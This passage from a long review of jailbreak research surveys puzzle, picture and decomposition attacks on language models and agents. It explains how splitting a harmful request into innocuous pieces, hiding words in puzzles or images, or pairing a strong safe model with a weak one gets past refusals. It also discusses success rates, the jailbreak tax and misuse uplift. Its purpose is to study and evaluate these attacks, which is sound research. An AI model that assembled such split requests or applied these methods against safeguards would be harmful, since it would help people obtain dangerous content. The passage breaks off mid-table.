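| Qwen3-VL 30B | 22% | 55% | 58% | 20% |

The unsplit request had success rates of 9% to 22%, so Chen and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that it consistently fails. The contrast is still large, and it is unusually informative because the other pictures stayed the same. The attack needed both splitting and pictures, since neither had much effect alone. One plausible explanation is that refusal training covers text much better than writing in pictures, and that a complete harmful request is easy to recognise even in pictures.

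The requests were often split crudely. In the paper's worked example, one of the three questions still openly concerns a crime, so it hardly meets the condition of local incompleteness. The model could have refused that question without relating it to the others. Its failure to do so may have more to do with how it treats text in pictures than with its ability to recognize the harmful purpose of several questions that look innocent separately.

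### Harder puzzles and weaker models

A harder puzzle could help the attacker by hiding the request better, or hurt the attacker if the model can't solve it. *PUZZLED* has evidence of both. In a separate run with 100 requests, the number of hidden words varied from one to six. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied more often as the number rose. Llama 3.1 8B complied fairly often when few words were hidden, but its compliance rate dropped sharply as more were hidden, most of all with crosswords.

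The picture attacks mostly follow the pattern seen with Claude. Three parts worked better than two on all three Qwen models. When Jiang and colleagues raised the share of letters hidden in each chosen word from 20% to 60%, the success rate on GPT-4.1 nano rose from 23% to 71% in one category and rose steadily in two others.

Hiding more of a request takes alarming words out of view, but it also gives the model more to work out. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra work distracts the model from safety, but their results offer little support for this. Leaving out the sums changed the success rate on GPT-4o mini by about three percentage points or less in three categories. In the fourth, the rate fell by ten points, a difference of only three requests.

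Chen and colleagues also favour distraction as an explanation, but their evidence is stronger for small models than for large ones. Removing the nine unrelated pictures lowered the attack's success rate from 48% to 31% on the 4B model and from 53% to 27% on the 8B model, but hardly changed it on the 30B model (58% and 57%). For the more capable models, concealment seems more important than the effort of solving the puzzle.

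Weak models may resist these attacks because they can't solve the puzzles. *PUZZLED* argues that larger models are more vulnerable, but it relies on rumoured sizes, and even these don't fit well. The attack had its second-highest success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash, supposedly one of the smaller models. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are stronger evidence. It complied with 63 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests when they were posed as anagrams, 39 as word searches and 34 as crosswords. The requests were the same each time, so a general reluctance to help with them can't explain the difference, and Llama probably failed to solve many of the crosswords.

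An attack's success rate doesn't show whether the model rebuilt the request, because a model that solves the puzzle and refuses gets the same score as one that never solves it. Harmless questions avoid this problem, since the model has no reason to refuse them. In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues put harmless science questions into 28 known jailbreaks, most of them ciphers, and gave them to Claude models of different strengths (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). In transcripts from three of the models, the ability to decode the question correlated strongly with getting the right answer (0.79). Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not.

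Weak models' limits therefore give them some protection, but only against attacks that require more inference than they can manage. DrAttack requires so little inference that this protection should hardly matter. Its success rate on OpenAI's models shows no upward trend with capability. It was 84% on GPT-3.5, 80% on GPT-4, 73% on GPT-4 Turbo and 77% on GPT-4o.

### What a success rate counts

The choice of requests can affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack. Li and colleagues also tried DrAttack on three other collections of requests. On GPT-4, it succeeded with 75% of the requests from JailbreakBench, five of ten long requests from another collection, and only 24% of the requests from a third.

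Results from small test sets are noisy. If an attack works half the time, a test with 30 requests will often give a success rate as low as 40% or as high as 60%, and occasionally one near a third or two thirds. Jiang and colleagues got very different results when they changed only the background of the picture that carried the letters. In one category, the attack on GPT-4.1 nano succeeded in 35% of cases with a background related to the request and in 68% with an unrelated one. In another category, the unrelated background did worse. The background may have a real effect, but categories of this size are too small to show it reliably.

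The number of attempts also differs between studies. The attack by Chen and colleagues succeeded with 53% of the requests in a single run on Qwen3-VL 8B, and with 82% in at least one of five runs. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (Tian and Tandon, 2026) reports a larger difference, although its attack mixes a whole request with unrelated tasks instead of splitting it. The small model Qwen3-4B complied with 3% of the requests when asked once directly, and with 96% in at least one of 101 attempts, 100 of which disguised the request. Both ways of counting are legitimate, since a real attacker can try again, but the resulting rates aren't comparable.

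The studies also differ in how they judge answers. The two that used GPT-4o as a judge set different cut-off scores, and Chen and colleagues used a judge that classifies text as safe or unsafe but does not check whether it does what the attacker wanted. None of these judges tests whether the instructions in an answer work. For example, a lemon cake recipe with salt in place of sugar would probably get a high score because it is detailed, fluent and on topic.

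### How good the answers are

Because researchers can't reasonably try out harmful instructions to see whether they work, they can instead put exam questions with known answers into a jailbreak and compare the model's scores with its usual ones. The drop in scores is called the jailbreak tax.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4 with two attacks that both split up the request and make the model disguise its answer. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right when asked normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The last score is little better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options. In the baker example, the chatbot would hand over a lemon cake recipe but get the quantities and oven temperature wrong.

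Zhu and colleagues found much smaller losses of accuracy in newer models, using GPQA Diamond and four sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of phrasing the task and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They did the same for the model without a jailbreak. If *A*₀ is the accuracy without a jailbreak and *A* the accuracy with one, the relative loss is 1 − *A*/*A*₀. Averaged over all the jailbreaks and tests, it was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. The figures for GPQA Diamond alone are as follows.

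| Model | No jailbreak | Average over 28 jailbreaks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

By the same measure, Opus 4 lost 34% and 56% in the earlier test. Sonnet 4.5, which has the same normal score, lost an average of 24%. The choice of attacks can explain this difference, but model capability can't. The two attacks on Opus 4 combined fragmentation with a disguised answer, while the 28 attacks include some very light ones, such as replacing letters with similar-looking numbers. Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that add more text to the prompt generally reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69). Trying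 ten phrasings and keeping the best may also have recovered some of the loss.

The 7.7% average may not hold for puzzle attacks, because only a few of the 28 jailbreaks fragment the request and most of the others use ciphers or other disguises. Several jailbreaks still caused large performance losses even in the strongest model. The average therefore doesn't show that any given puzzle attack on Opus 4.6 causes almost no loss, nor do the losses in Opus 4 show how its successors will perform.

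The loss also depends on the type of task. Across all the models, it was almost twice as large on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, as on a test that mainly requires recall (21.8% against 12.0%). On questions about planning cloning experiments, Opus 4.6 fell from 97.0% to 73.2% even with maximum thinking. In a preliminary trial with nine jailbreaks, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out longer biology tasks as an agent, and the average loss was 40%. The agent often failed to stay in the cipher it was supposed to use, so this figure doesn't show how large the loss would have been in a fully disguised attack.

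Multiple-choice questions are probably easier than the help a serious attacker wants, which may involve many dependent steps and no list of options. But the losses shrink as models improve, and Zhu and colleagues reasonably advise developers not to rely on them as a safeguard. A puzzle that one model can't solve may be easy enough for the next that it still has the capacity to answer well.

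## Tests in which the pieces are answered separately

Decomposition attacks don't need to exploit the model's own reasoning, because the target model gets only separate, harmless-looking questions and never has to infer the whole goal. The answers are harmless too, unlike in payload splitting. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, point out that a model that joins hidden strings still has to write out the forbidden text, which an output filter can catch. If the attacker joins the answers elsewhere, the combined text never passes through the developer's filters.

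Counting forbidden answers is therefore no use as a test. Researchers have to compare what the attacker ends up with to what the attacker could have produced without the target model.

### Two models that fail alone

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt made this comparison in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. In the simplest version, a person divides a task between the strong, safe model and the weak, less restricted one. For the lemon cake, the strong model would write an excellent recipe for a plain sponge, and the weak model would add the lemon.

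One task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote a sound program without being told about any flaw, and the weak model then edited the flaw in. The test used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. GPT-4 judged whether each of the 300 results worked and contained the flaw.

| Weak model | Alone, in one step | Alone, in two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
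|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, whether it did the task in one step or two. In the two-step column, Llama 2 70B hardly improved when it did both steps itself, and Mistral and Mixtral did worse. Splitting the task was therefore not enough, and the improvement came from the strong model's work.

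The paper's introduction features the result for Llama 2 70B, the most striking in the table. Working alone, Mixtral did slightly better than the others, and adding Opus raised its success rate by only six percentage points, which could be due to chance. The experiment also worked with images. A generator that refuses to draw nudity made an innocent picture, and a weaker generator edited it. For unusual scenes, such as lunch in space, the pair succeeded in 30% of cases, while neither generator succeeded in more than 2% alone.

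For tasks with no obvious split, Jones and colleagues had the weak model think of three harmless tasks related to the harmful one. The strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. In the cake example, the weak model would ask for recipes for an orange loaf, a lime tart and a glazed sponge, then write the lemon cake recipe itself. The researchers tried this with 130 requests for hacking scripts. Mixtral succeeded on 10.8% of them alone and on 21.5% with help from Claude 3 Opus. Opus alone succeeded on 1.5%.

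GPT-4 judged these scripts too, and a language model had written the tasks, so nobody knows how well the results would apply to real use. Jones and colleagues also made only weak attempts to jailbreak the strong models, and they acknowledge that a better jailbreak might have outperformed the combination on some tasks.

### How much the answers give away

Glukhov and colleagues measured how much an attacker learns from the target model's answers. They used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A small language model served as the attacker. Before the attack, the researchers recorded the probability *p*_before that this model assigned to the correct option.

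The attacker model then writes three subquestions, sends them to the target, and extracts the useful part of each answer. It writes three more in light of what it has learned. Finally it returns to the original question with its notes, and the researchers record the new probability, *p*_after. They define the leakage as

*p*_after × log(*p*_after / *p*_before).

An attacker with no idea which of four options is right gives each a probability of 0.25. If the answers raise the right option's probability to 0.80, the leakage in natural logarithms is 0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.25) = 0.80 × ln 3.2 ≈ 0.93. The leakage is zero if the answers leave that probability unchanged, and negative if they mislead the attacker into lowering it.

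The logarithm alone would be a poor measure of risk because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so both would score ln 9, or about 2.20. In the first case, though, the attacker now has the answer, while in the second the attacker still gives the right answer a probability below 1%. Multiplying by *p*_after changes the scores to 1.98 and 0.02.

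The score still depends heavily on the probability the attacker model first gave the right answer. A rise from 0.01 to 0.80 scores 3.51, almost four times as much as a rise from 0.25 to 0.80, although the final probability is the same. A few questions on which the model started with high confidence in a wrong answer can therefore raise an average considerably.

### Splitting compared with jailbreaking

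Glukhov and colleagues compared their attack with PAIR, an ordinary jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. The target was Llama 3.1 70B with filters on its input and output. The researchers used only questions that the main filter flagged as unsafe, 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry, so that asking directly would not work.

| Attacker model | Subject | Leakage, split questions | Leakage, PAIR | *p*-value |
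|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Splitting leaked more than PAIR on average in all four comparisons, but the difference for Mistral in chemistry was not statistically significant. The filters also flagged the split questions less often. With Mistral in chemistry, they raised 0.30 flags per split attack, compared with 2.07 per PAIR attack. PAIR's task was harder because it had to disguise a question that the filter was known to flag and still get a clear choice between the options, while a split attack can learn something from every answer. Glukhov and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason for PAIR's lower scores.

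In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, a revised version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) object to testing with WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of these questions when asked directly, so an attacker with access to either model would have no reason to split them. The comparison with PAIR is still fair, because the filter in that experiment did block direct questions, but it provides little evidence about models that answer freely. Brown and colleagues object similarly to the tasks in the Jones experiment. Claude 3 Opus had refused nearly all the requests for hacking scripts, but the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the examples given in the paper.

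Brown and colleagues therefore generated new biology questions and kept 50 that weak models usually got wrong and safety-trained Claude models refused. Three strong models that seldom refuse also had to agree on the answer. This agreement replaces an expert's answer key, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, split the questions and combined the answers. Every attack could call the target up to 12 times per question. The table shows the share of questions that each method got right, with the best of four jailbreaks in the third column.

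| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split questions | Split by a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

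For the last column, Brown and colleagues trained Qwen on 700 examples of splitting harmless exam questions. They report that this version did best on four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one of the jailbreaks scored slightly higher on that model.

Without the extra training, splitting worked less well than the best jailbreak on every model except GPT-5. The comparison is slightly unfair to splitting, since an attacker wouldn't know in advance which of the four jailbreaks would work best. GPT-5 resisted the jailbreaks far better than the other models did, but it was much less resistant to split questions. If developers get better at stopping jailbreaks, attackers may have more reason to split their requests, though a single model is weak evidence for a trend.

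On the original WMDP questions, which the target was willing to answer, splitting gave lower accuracy than asking directly. The attacker model may ask about the wrong things or combine the answers badly. Splitting therefore makes sense only if the target would otherwise refuse.

### Pieces that models still refuse

GPT-5 answered just 48.3% of the subquestions in the biology test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. The subquestions are supposed to be harmless, but these models evidently treated many of them as suspicious. Some of the subquestions that Brown and colleagues print, from a smaller cybersecurity test, reveal a harmful purpose. The attack still worked because the answers the attacker did get were enough.

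Liao and colleagues looked at such refusals more closely in August 2026. They took 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas, and had a Qwen model without refusal training turn each goal into five neutrally worded questions. Eight target models each answered all 3,000 questions, answering each one without seeing the others. The Qwen model then combined each target's answers into a final text and was told to add nothing of its own.

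A judge model sorted the targets' answers into full refusals, partial refusals and answers with no refusal. About 90% of all answers contained no refusal. GPT-5.2 refused fully in 1.80% of cases and partially in 19.23%, the highest partial rate among the eight models. In a partial refusal, the model declines to help with the harmful purpose but then gives related information. Our chatbot might say that it can't discuss lemon cakes, then explain how acid affects a batter and when to add a glaze. An attacker collecting pieces can ignore the refusal and use the information.

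DeepSeek-Chat fully refused more often than any other model (11.07%), and the texts made from its answers compared poorly with those from most of the larger Qwen and Gemma models. Liao and colleagues attribute the poor results to the refusals, which left less material to combine. Against this kind of attack, a polite refusal followed by helpful background may protect less than a short refusal.

GPT-5.2's partial refusals don't show that it worked out the hidden goals. In the example Liao and colleagues print, the rewritten question still openly mentions a deception, so the model may have just reacted to the wording.

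### Larger models give more useful pieces

Liao and colleagues also tested whether larger models help the attacker more. Four judge models compared two final texts for the same goal and chose the one that would be more useful in practice, and at least three had to agree. In both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the larger models usually won. In the Jones experiment, too, four of the five weak models did best at writing flawed programs when they worked with the strongest of three Claude 3 models. One would expect this, since a more capable model gives better answers to the separate questions.

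The size of the difference is harder to determine. The judges often disagreed. When they compared the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, all four chose the same winner for only 38.7% of the goals. When judges instead scored each text separately from 0 to 1, the Qwen3 models averaged 0.85 (0.6B), 0.94 (8B) and 0.96 (32B), and most individual scores were 1.

The score of 0.85 for Qwen3 0.6B is suspiciously high, since a model that small gets a great many facts wrong. Texts can score well under the scoring rule by being convincing and specific, whether or not they are right, which may explain the result. Alternatively, the combining model may have added more of its own knowledge than its instructions allowed. Either way, the scores probably understate the difference between small and large models.

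A smaller experiment supports a theoretical bound that Liao and colleagues derive for this risk. They trained tiny language models on web text mixed with the separate facts behind 100 how-to instructions, but left out the instructions themselves. Wider models (those with more numbers in each layer) gave the missing instructions a higher probability. The missing instructions were also more probable than a control built from another 100 instructions, by a margin that grew with width. This suggests that larger models are better at using scattered facts, but the experiment tested learning from training text, which is very different from an attacker questioning a chatbot.

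### Agents that carry out the steps

An agent can carry out tasks for an attacker as well as answer questions. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav gave seven agents the 253 tasks of *Hidden in Plain Sight*, each first as a single instruction and then as separate steps. The agents worked in a simulated office with databases, file storage and a chat system.

The researchers cleared the conversation after every step, so the agents could see earlier steps only through the changes they had made to files and databases. The experiment therefore tests decomposition, not whether an agent acts on a goal it has inferred.

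| Agents | Refused whole task | Refused any step | Completed whole task | Completed through steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents (range) | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3. The completion figures are more reliable than most success rates in this field because about three quarters of the checks looked only at the system itself, for example at whether a certain row had appeared in a database, and didn't rely on a judge's opinion.

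When the agents failed to finish a task in steps, execution errors were usually the cause. Refusals caused the rest of the failures, between 2.8% and 32.1% depending on the agent. More capable models did not always complete more tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer than GPT-5 mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. They ran the larger models only once, so a small difference might not appear in repeat runs.

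The agent study also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusal training on the whole tasks. It never refused and never completed a task. This shows that the whole tasks were too hard for a weak model, but such a model might still have managed some of the steps, in which case the attacker would not have needed a stronger agent for them. Jones and colleagues had checked for this by having the weak model do both steps itself, but the agent study has no such control.

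### What the attacker could already do

Brown and colleagues call the attacker's gain misuse uplift. For a set of harmful tasks *T*, they define it as

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

where *r*_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*_weak is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly.

GPT-5 got 45.3% of the biology questions right when the attacker split them. An attacker could already get about 25% right by guessing among the four options, and the weak model did about that well. The uplift is therefore closer to 20 percentage points, or 25 with the trained splitter, than to the 44 points found by comparing with GPT-5's score of 1.3% when asked directly.

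The gain was smaller in cybersecurity than in biology. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' greater willingness to answer cybersecurity questions directly. That would reduce the advantage of splitting a question over asking it directly, but it is less clear why it would reduce uplift, which is the advantage over the weak model. The cybersecurity test also had only 15 questions, so each one counts for almost seven percentage points.

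Uplift also depends on the attacker's own model. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with much stronger open models in place of Qwen2.5 7B.

| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

Qwen3 235B gained nothing from GPT-5 and 12 points from Gemini. Llama gained the most, but its starting score was low partly because it refused some of the questions. An attacker can remove refusal training from an open model fairly cheaply, so a more realistic baseline would be Llama without that training, and part of its gain would disappear. A split attack on a closed model is less useful to an attacker who can already do more with free models.

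Not every study of decomposition measures uplift. Liao and colleagues compared target models only with one another. They did not compare the results with what the combining model could have written alone or what the targets would have said if asked directly, so the study shows which model helps an attacker more, but not whether any of them adds much.

Puzzle tests generally leave out this baseline too. When a model complied with a request in *PUZZLED*, a weaker model might have given the attacker the same information without a puzzle. Brown and colleagues found that with only a simple jailbreak template, most of the models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime requests in HarmBench, a widely used test collection. Researchers could measure uplift in a puzzle test by first giving the plain requests to an unrestricted weak model, then counting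 only the help that the puzzle added.

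## Controlled comparisons of stated and inferred requests

One explanation of why an attack works is that it is a self-reasoning exploit. This explanation assumes that the model refuses a harmful goal when the user states it, can reconstruct the same goal from pieces, and does not reliably refuse to serve the goal after reconstructing it.

### Two other explanations

When our chatbot answers the lemon cake riddle, it might turn the notes about butter, grated peel and loaf tins into a list without inferring that they describe a lemon cake. It would then have no inferred goal to refuse.

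Alternatively, the chatbot's refusals may have depended on the wording of the request rather than its goal. If training taught the chatbot to refuse only messages that contain "lemon cake", splitting the request would remove those words. The chatbot would then comply for the same reason that it would comply with an unsplit request for a citrus loaf.

These explanations call for different remedies. A chatbot that reacts to particular words needs training on more varied wording. If the chatbot already infers that it is writing a lemon cake recipe, varied wording won't help, and it has to learn to apply the ban to what it infers.

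### One hundred requests in four versions

Fu and colleagues designed the most direct test of the three premises. They took the first 100 requests in AdvBench and made four versions of each, one that stated the request and three that split it. Every version ended with the same neutral question, which asked the model to describe the procedure in the inserted facts, so differences between the versions can't come from the way the user asks.

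| Version | Pieces | The same version for a lemon cake |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 1 | "Write out a recipe for lemon cake." |
| Aggregation | 2 | One note lists flour, butter, eggs, sugar, a sour yellow fruit and a loaf tin. The other gives the mixing and baking steps. |
| Chain | 3 | Grate the peel of a sour yellow fruit. Stir the peel from note 1 into a batter. Bake the batter from note 2 in a loaf tin. |
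| Bridge | 4 | A certain fruit is yellow. It is too sour to eat by the slice. Its peel flavours a butter batter. The batter bakes in a loaf tin. |

The pieces came either with no added text or at random places in an extract of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens from old books. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 64,000 tokens is the length of a short novel.) Fu and colleagues ran the resulting 1,200 prompts on 15 models.

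Gemini 2.0 Flash judged each response against the original request, and only the top score of 5 counted as unsafe. Two other judge models gave the same score as Gemini more than 96% of the time on a sample of responses from four models, so the choice of judge probably made little difference.

### How far safety fell

The table shows the safety ratios, averaged over the 15 models.

| Added text | Stated | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
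|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

With no added text, the models almost never fulfilled a stated request but fulfilled nearly half of the split ones, a gap of 44 percentage points. To estimate how much this gap depended on the choice of requests, Fu and colleagues recalculated it on 10,000 random resamples of the 100 requests, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 48 points. In both longer contexts, the gap was about 53 points.

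The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so 100 of its requests provide less information than 100 independent ones. When Golchin and Wetter (2026) merged near-identical requests in *Intent Laundering*, only 207 of the 520 remained. Still, the gap is large enough to exceed much wider margins of error, and it also appeared when Fu and colleagues ran three of the models on all 520 requests. In that test, the average for split requests fell from 81% with no added text to 47% at 64,000 tokens, while stated requests stayed above 97%.

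The averages conceal enormous differences between models. In the next table, the figures for split requests are averages of the three split versions.

| Model | Stated, no added text | Split, no added text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Split, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
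| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 91% | 98% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100% | 44% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 8% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 35% | 96% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 27% | 55% | 6% |

GPT-5.2 did best overall, but at 64,000 tokens it still fulfilled about one in five split requests, compared with none of the stated ones. Gemini 3 Flash fulfilled nearly all the split requests at that length, but it also fulfilled 45% of the stated ones, so much of its failure there came from the long text rather than inference. Even with no added text, its safety ratio fell from 100% on stated requests to 27% on split ones.

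General reasoning ability doesn't predict these results. Fu and colleagues list each model's mathematics score from a public leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of the 15 and GPT-4o mini the lowest, but with no added text their safety ratios for split requests were almost the same (35% and 33%). GPT-4.1 also did badly, and neither it nor GPT-4o mini writes out long reasoning before answering, so inferring a goal from notes evidently doesn't require a specialised reasoning model.

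### Can the models put the pieces together?

A response counts as safe when the model fails to reconstruct the request, as with the chatbot that replied with banana bread. Failed reconstruction could therefore explain some of the responses counted as safe, but not why the models fulfilled so many split requests.

Fu and colleagues checked this with harmless goals from similar subject areas, split in the same three ways. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed 95% to 100% of them in every split version and at every length. The accuracies are all multiples of 5%, so each probably comes from few examples, but a serious weakness at joining pieces would still have shown up.

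In the four-piece version, GPT-OSS-120B reconstructed all the harmless goals with no added text and 95% of them at 64,000 tokens, while its safety ratio on the harmful goals fell from 93% to 37%. The long text hardly affected its ability to combine the pieces, but it made the model far more likely to help with the harmful goals.

Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash became safer as the text grew longer. They may have refused more often, or they may have missed some of the pieces among the old books. A safety ratio can't distinguish between these explanations, and the harmless test didn't include either model.

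The stated version has a similar problem. GPT-OSS-20B carried out only 75% of harmless *stated* requests at 64,000 tokens, so it apparently overlooked or ignored a request in one piece more easily than several connected facts. Models may also have missed, rather than refused, some of the harmful stated requests that counted as safe at this length. Or a model could answer the final question literally and report that the text contains a request but no procedure. The results with no added text are therefore better evidence that models refuse stated goals.

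Only a score of 5 counts as a failure, so every counted failure is a response that did what the original request asked. But this strict threshold also makes the models look safer, because a 4 counts as safe even though it covers responses with prohibited content that don't directly fulfil the request. One response that the paper prints with a score of 4 walks through an attack on a computer system and adds a reminder to use the knowledge responsibly.

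### Notes that already contain the recipe

The experiment's greatest weakness is that the pieces can contain details of the answer, while the stated version contains only a request. For the two-piece version, Fu and colleagues told the splitting model to divide the whole harmful *answer* between the pieces.

This changes two things at once, because the model has to infer the goal but no longer has to supply the answer from its own knowledge. A chatbot might recognise the lemon cake and decide that it can tidy up a recipe the user already has, even though it would not provide one. That would be a questionable reading of the ban, but not a failure to apply it to an inferred goal.

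The four-piece version was supposed to require more inference from the target model. Under its instructions, the pieces should describe properties or mechanisms that force the model to identify the method itself. But in each of the three four-piece splits that the paper prints, one piece names a method that the model was meant to deduce.

The slight fall in the safety ratio from two pieces to four is poor evidence that deeper inference causes more failures, because the three structures also differ in the number of pieces and the links between them, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. They base their main claim on the gap between stated and split requests.

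The paper prints three responses that scored 5, and they differ in how much they add to the supplied facts. All three are from GPT-OSS-20B and answer the same hacking request. One mostly rearranges the facts into a table with explanations. The other two also add preparatory or follow-up steps that none of the pieces contained. The model evidently identified the kind of activity the pieces described, but three examples can't show how often the 15 models added steps of their own.

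Another control could settle much of this. Experimenters could put the complete harmful answer in the text as a single piece, labelled with its purpose, and ask the same neutral question. For the chatbot, that would be a full recipe under the heading "Lemon cake". If models refused to write up the labelled recipe but wrote up its scattered halves, the splitting would explain why they complied. If they wrote up both, the experiment would mainly show that models are too willing to rework harmful text.

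### Alarming words

The explanation based on wording assumes that splitting removes whatever sets off a refusal, but the validation found that just over half of the splits still had at least one piece with a hint of harm. The proportion was about the same for two, three and four pieces. In some of the printed examples, a piece openly names a weapon or a hacking tool. Models that reacted to any alarming word would have refused many of these prompts.

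Wording clearly has some influence on refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites earlier research that traced refusals of harmless prompts to models' attention to harmful-sounding words. Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labelling company Labelbox, argued that AdvBench mostly measures reactions to such words. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite the benchmark's requests in neutral language while keeping their purpose and details. Rewriting the requests this way, without splitting them into clues, raised the average attack success rate on ten models from 3.86% to 87.54%.

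If neutral wording alone has that effect, it might fully explain the gap that Fu and colleagues found. But the rewriting also moved real people and institutions into invented settings such as a game world, where our lemon cake might become a bakery's speciality. Fiction can weaken refusals by itself. GPT-5.1, which judged the responses, could also count them as successful at a lower level of harm than Fu and colleagues required.

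A deeper problem with using this result against the self-reasoning exploit is that the rewritten requests may be another example of an inferred goal. Golchin and Wetter describe their aim as implying the harmful intent instead of stating it, so a model that gave useful help may well have inferred what the user wanted.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found in a narrower test that individual words matter little. It compared AdvBench requests that contained words from a fixed list of alarming terms with those that did not. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every request in both groups, which would have hidden a modest effect, so Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. SmolLM2-1.7B refused 66% of the requests with alarming words and 59% of those without.

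Kwon selected existing requests without rewriting them, so even those without listed words openly described a harmful act. Both models are also far smaller than the ones in the main experiment. Given these limits, the two studies are compatible. A model may be able to refuse without seeing any particular word but may still need a plain description of the goal. For example, a ban that works for "lemon cake" and "citrus loaf with lemon peel" could still fail for a baker's quest in a fantasy game.

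This makes the explanation based on wording more plausible, but also harder to distinguish from a self-reasoning exploit. Both predict that a model will refuse a plain description and comply with an indirect one. They differ on whether the model had worked out the goal by the time it complied. We can't determine which is correct by comparing stated and split requests, however large the difference in compliance is.

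### The same pieces in different surroundings

Comparing split requests with one another helps to rule out wording as the reason for a difference in safety, because the pieces can stay exactly the same. The added books provide one such comparison. With no added text, GPT-OSS-120B was safe on 91% of the split requests, so it could usually recognise a problem in the pieces. At 64,000 tokens, it was safe on 40%, although the pieces still contained all the same alarming words. The full set of 520 requests gave almost the same result (91% and 46%).

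With the long text, the model's safety ratio for stated requests only fell from 100% to 98%, so the text alone didn't stop it from refusing. The pattern was similar but weaker on the HarmBench requests. With no added text, splitting made little difference to GPT-OSS-120B, which was safe on 92% to 96% of split requests and 97% of stated ones. At 64,000 tokens, it was safe on about 70% of the split requests and 91% of the stated ones.

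Fu and colleagues also varied the distance between the pieces while keeping the amount of surrounding text the same. The figures are averages over texts of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

| Model | Pieces next to each other | Within a quarter of the text | Throughout the text |
|---|---|---|---|
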